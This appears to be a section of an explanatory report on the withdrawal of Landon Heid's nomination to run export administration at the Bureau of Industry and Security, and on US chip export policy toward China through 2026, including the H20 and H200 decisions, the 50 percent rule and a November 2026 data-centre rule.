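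## Why was the nomination withdrawn, and what happened next?

Trump withdrew Heid's nomination on 10 September 2025, four months after the Senate Banking Committee approved it. His message to the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), gives no reason. Trump sent the Senate five nominations for other agencies the same day but did not nominate a replacement for Heid.

Neither Heid nor a White House spokesman responded to Freifeld, who covered the withdrawal for Reuters the next day. BIS and the White House also did not respond to Export Compliance Daily. Freifeld reported that Heid was by then on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy.

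White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly apparently indicated later that Heid would stay at the council and work on Asia policy, according to Devdiscourse's *Trump Withdraws Landon Heid's Nomination Amid U.S.-China Tech Tensions*, a summary of news agency reports. She gave no reason for the withdrawal. The summary calls Heid "a crucial figure" in Trump's Asia strategy, but it paraphrases Kelly, so those may not be her words.

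### Possible explanations

Freifeld quoted one outside expert, Chris McGuire, who had left the State Department that summer. McGuire called the withdrawal "very concerning" and wrote on X that he feared the administration planned to weaken restrictions on selling the most advanced US technology to China.

McGuire knows the controls well and had a stake in them, having helped to design them. He led research at a congressional commission that recommended controls on China in 2021, and was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Why Trump Took America's Top Tech CEOs to China*. The post that Freifeld quoted expressed a fear and did not claim inside knowledge of the decision.

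Kelly's statement suggests that the White House preferred to keep Heid where he was. Something similar had happened to Michael Jensen, a retired Air Force officer. Trump withdrew Jensen's nomination for a senior Pentagon job in May 2025, and by July Jensen was running Latin American and Canadian affairs at the council, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (2025). Kelly did not say that this was the reason for Heid's withdrawal, but if it was, his views on China need not have been the problem.

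The nomination may also have run into trouble in the Senate, where Heid had been waiting for a final vote since May, but neither Freifeld nor Export Compliance Daily mentioned a senator holding it up. Unexplained withdrawals were not unusual at the time. On 29 September Trump told the Senate that he had withdrawn Chris Pratt, the nominee to run political-military affairs at the State Department, and Export Compliance Daily could not find out why.

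### Chip policy in the summer of 2025

McGuire had reason to worry. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to meet the Biden administration's limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, and the administration reversed the restriction that month. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

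Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the chips would help China through a shortage until it could make its own. An unnamed administration official replied that exporters still needed licences for a chip the previous administration had left uncontrolled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* also lists the restriction of the H20 among the bureau's achievements. Tobin and the official could both be right, because a licence requirement does little to limit sales if officials intend to grant the licences.

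Controls other than those on the H20 chip also became part of trade talks. In May the administration restricted exports of chip-design software after China cut off exports of rare earths, and it lifted those restrictions in July when Beijing agreed to resume some sales. A former official who had worked for both Trump and Biden told The Wire China not to expect much on export controls until Trump had most of what he wanted on trade.

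But the administration also tightened some controls. On 29 August it issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to ship chipmaking equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries. Heid had wanted tougher controls on China, and this rule fits that aim better than the H20 decision does.

None of this shows why Trump withdrew the nomination. He had reversed the H20 restriction almost two months earlier, so he evidently did not need to remove Heid to do that. The Wire China also reported that decisions on AI policy increasingly rested with a few people, particularly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks. Under Secretary Kessler, who would have been Heid's boss, reportedly had limited access to Lutnick. An assistant secretary who disagreed with a chip deal would have had little chance of stopping it.

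### Heid at the National Security Council

Heid's title at the council and the date he joined do not appear to be public. He worked for the House Select Committee on China until Trump picked him for the Commerce job in February 2025, and he was at the council by 11 September.

More information is hard to find because the council publishes no organisation chart. The Institute for Global Affairs explains that the council's staff do not need Senate approval and that the public cannot obtain White House files under the Freedom of Information Act.

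In April Trump fired David Feith, the council's senior director for technology and national security, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed the technology directorate, which had played a large part in designing the Biden-era chip controls, and set up a team for supply chain security instead. Heid's experience would have suited the technology directorate, but Kelly described his work as Asia policy, which may or may not have included chip sales to China.

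Council staff can influence export controls but have no legal power over them. They work out the details of policy in committees with assistant secretaries from the departments. If the Senate had confirmed Heid, he could have argued Commerce's case in those meetings and then directed the officials who wrote the rule. On the council's staff, he could help prepare a decision but had no authority over the licensing officers.

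There appears to be no public record of Heid taking a later job, or of him commenting since then on the withdrawal or chip policy, so it is unclear whether he still works at the council.

### The vacancy and Abby Warren

Steven Haines was filling the export administration job when Trump withdrew Heid's nomination. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that Haines was waiting for the Senate to confirm him to a different post, assistant secretary for industry and analysis at Commerce's International Trade Administration.

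Haines had also worked on China. At the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 2018 and 2019, he translated Chinese sources and assessed China's work on emerging technologies, according to a résumé published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He also wrote briefings on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that Heid had warned senators about. The résumé does not show what Haines thinks about chip sales, but his selection as the stand-in gives little support to the idea that the White House wanted to keep people who worry about China out of the office.

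In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security still listed Haines as "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the assistant secretary for Export Administration. An official in that role does the parts of the job that the law does not reserve for a confirmed or formally acting officeholder. By then the bureau had a permanent assistant secretary for Export Enforcement, David Peters.

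Longtime officials left BIS during this period, new regulations slowed and the average wait for commercially sensitive licences rose sharply, according to Timura and Toussaint (2026) in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*. The empty post may have made these problems worse, but it cannot be the main cause, because The Wire China had reported before the withdrawal that licence approvals had become very slow, with tens of thousands of applications waiting. It also reported that the bureau had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licensing.

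Trump later nominated Abby Warren for the post. The Senate Banking Committee held her hearing on 23 July 2026, more than ten months after the withdrawal, according to the committee's *Chairman Scott* (2026). Tim Scott, who had also chaired Heid's hearing, told Warren that export controls were among the country's most important tools for keeping sensitive technology from its adversaries. He added that her decisions would affect small businesses, the technology sector and American competitiveness.

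After the hearing, Abby Warren still needed approval from the committee and then the full Senate. The committee's account dates from the day of the hearing, so it does not cover whether the Senate has since confirmed her.

### The 50 percent rule

On 29 September 2025, less than three weeks after Trump withdrew the nomination, BIS issued a version of the rule Heid had proposed. Under this version, BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners, as the Treasury does. Heid's reported remarks had left open whether the stakes would be combined.

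The rule covered companies owned by parties on the Entity List or the BIS list of military end users, and by certain people and firms under Treasury sanctions. An exporter who knew that a customer had a listed owner, but could not find out the size of the stake, had to apply for a licence unless an exception was available. Exporters therefore had to do much of the work of tracing ownership, as critics of such a rule had feared.

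The rule was in force for six weeks. Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to a trade truce. Under the truce, China suspended new controls on rare earths, and BIS suspended the 50 percent rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Subsidiaries of listed companies could again buy many products that their parents could not, unless BIS had listed the subsidiaries too.

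The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and the rule would return the next day unless the government extended the suspension. Timura and Toussaint wrote in January 2026, too early to report whether the government did so.

There is no public evidence that Heid worked on the BIS rule. He had described it to senators in April, but the Treasury had used the same test for years, so the idea was readily available. The suspension also doesn't show that he lost an argument inside the White House. The same caution applies to the other policies he discussed with senators.

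### Chip sales to China

Heid had called BIS a national security agency and told Senator Elizabeth Warren that China's Communist Party was more determined than anyone else to get American AI. In written answers published by the Senate Banking Committee, he also said export controls were critical to keeping harmful technology from adversaries. The administration's later decisions on Nvidia appear to conflict with that position.

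In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy from a presumption of refusing such sales to reviewing applications case by case, subject to conditions.

After the H20 reversal, Rhodium Group asked whether it was a shallow transaction or a lasting change in policy. The H200 decision suggests a lasting change, at least for chips below the newest generation. Supporters of such sales want to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group doubted this would work, because Beijing is determined to end that dependence.

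Heid might still have accepted the H200 decision. He had said he would weigh competitiveness and jobs as long as security did not suffer, and an official who thought the H200 was too old to be dangerous could approve its sale on those terms. Heid has not said publicly what he thinks of the decision.

### The pace of new rules

Heid had told Elizabeth Warren that BIS should update its chip controls frequently, but he would not commit to a schedule. The bureau "appeared relatively inactive" for most of the administration's first year and a half, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The law firm attributes this partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. BIS added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, compared with 466 in 2023.

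On 13 March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, about two weeks after other agencies began reviewing it. The draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An American official told Freifeld that the proposal had never been more than a draft.

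### The November 2026 chip rule

The chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is closer to what Heid promised senators, which was to work to stop China from accessing controlled technology remotely as well as through imports. The rule controls the supply of chips to foreign data centres, making it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence if an exporter knows that a data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies. A data centre that starts serving them after receiving its chips also needs a licence, and a data centre that was already serving them has 90 days to get one. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the effect will depend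 on how many it approves.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. A Chinese social media company could still rent advanced chips abroad to pick videos for its users, but it would face the restrictions if it used a large number of them to train a general AI model. Elizabeth Warren had asked Heid about a different issue, the remote use of chip-design software.

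The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also fits Heid's complaint about smuggling and "third-country carve outs". BIS considers chips sent to any of the five unusually likely to end up with other buyers. Senator Jim Banks had raised Malaysia and Singapore with Heid in connection with DeepSeek.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants Nvidia chips for a data centre near Singapore. The seller needs a licence because of the destination. If an American company owned the data centre, the seller would not need that licence, provided the necessary reports were filed. But the seller would still need a licence if it knew the American owner planned to rent a large share of the computing power to a Chinese AI developer.

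BIS warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Heid had suggested tariffs to discourage allies' companies from taking over business that American companies had given up in China. Both ideas use access to the American market to make other governments cooperate. The rule also gives the US government more oversight of certain foreign chip designers whose advanced chips are made in other countries. Heid had said that the United States could not allow Huawei to keep advancing in chipmaking, but had not proposed this or any other specific measure to prevent it.

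The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule is harder to compare with Heid's views, because he did not say in his answers to senators whether buyers outside China should face caps. The November rule drops the worldwide licence requirement, but the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the new five-country list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.
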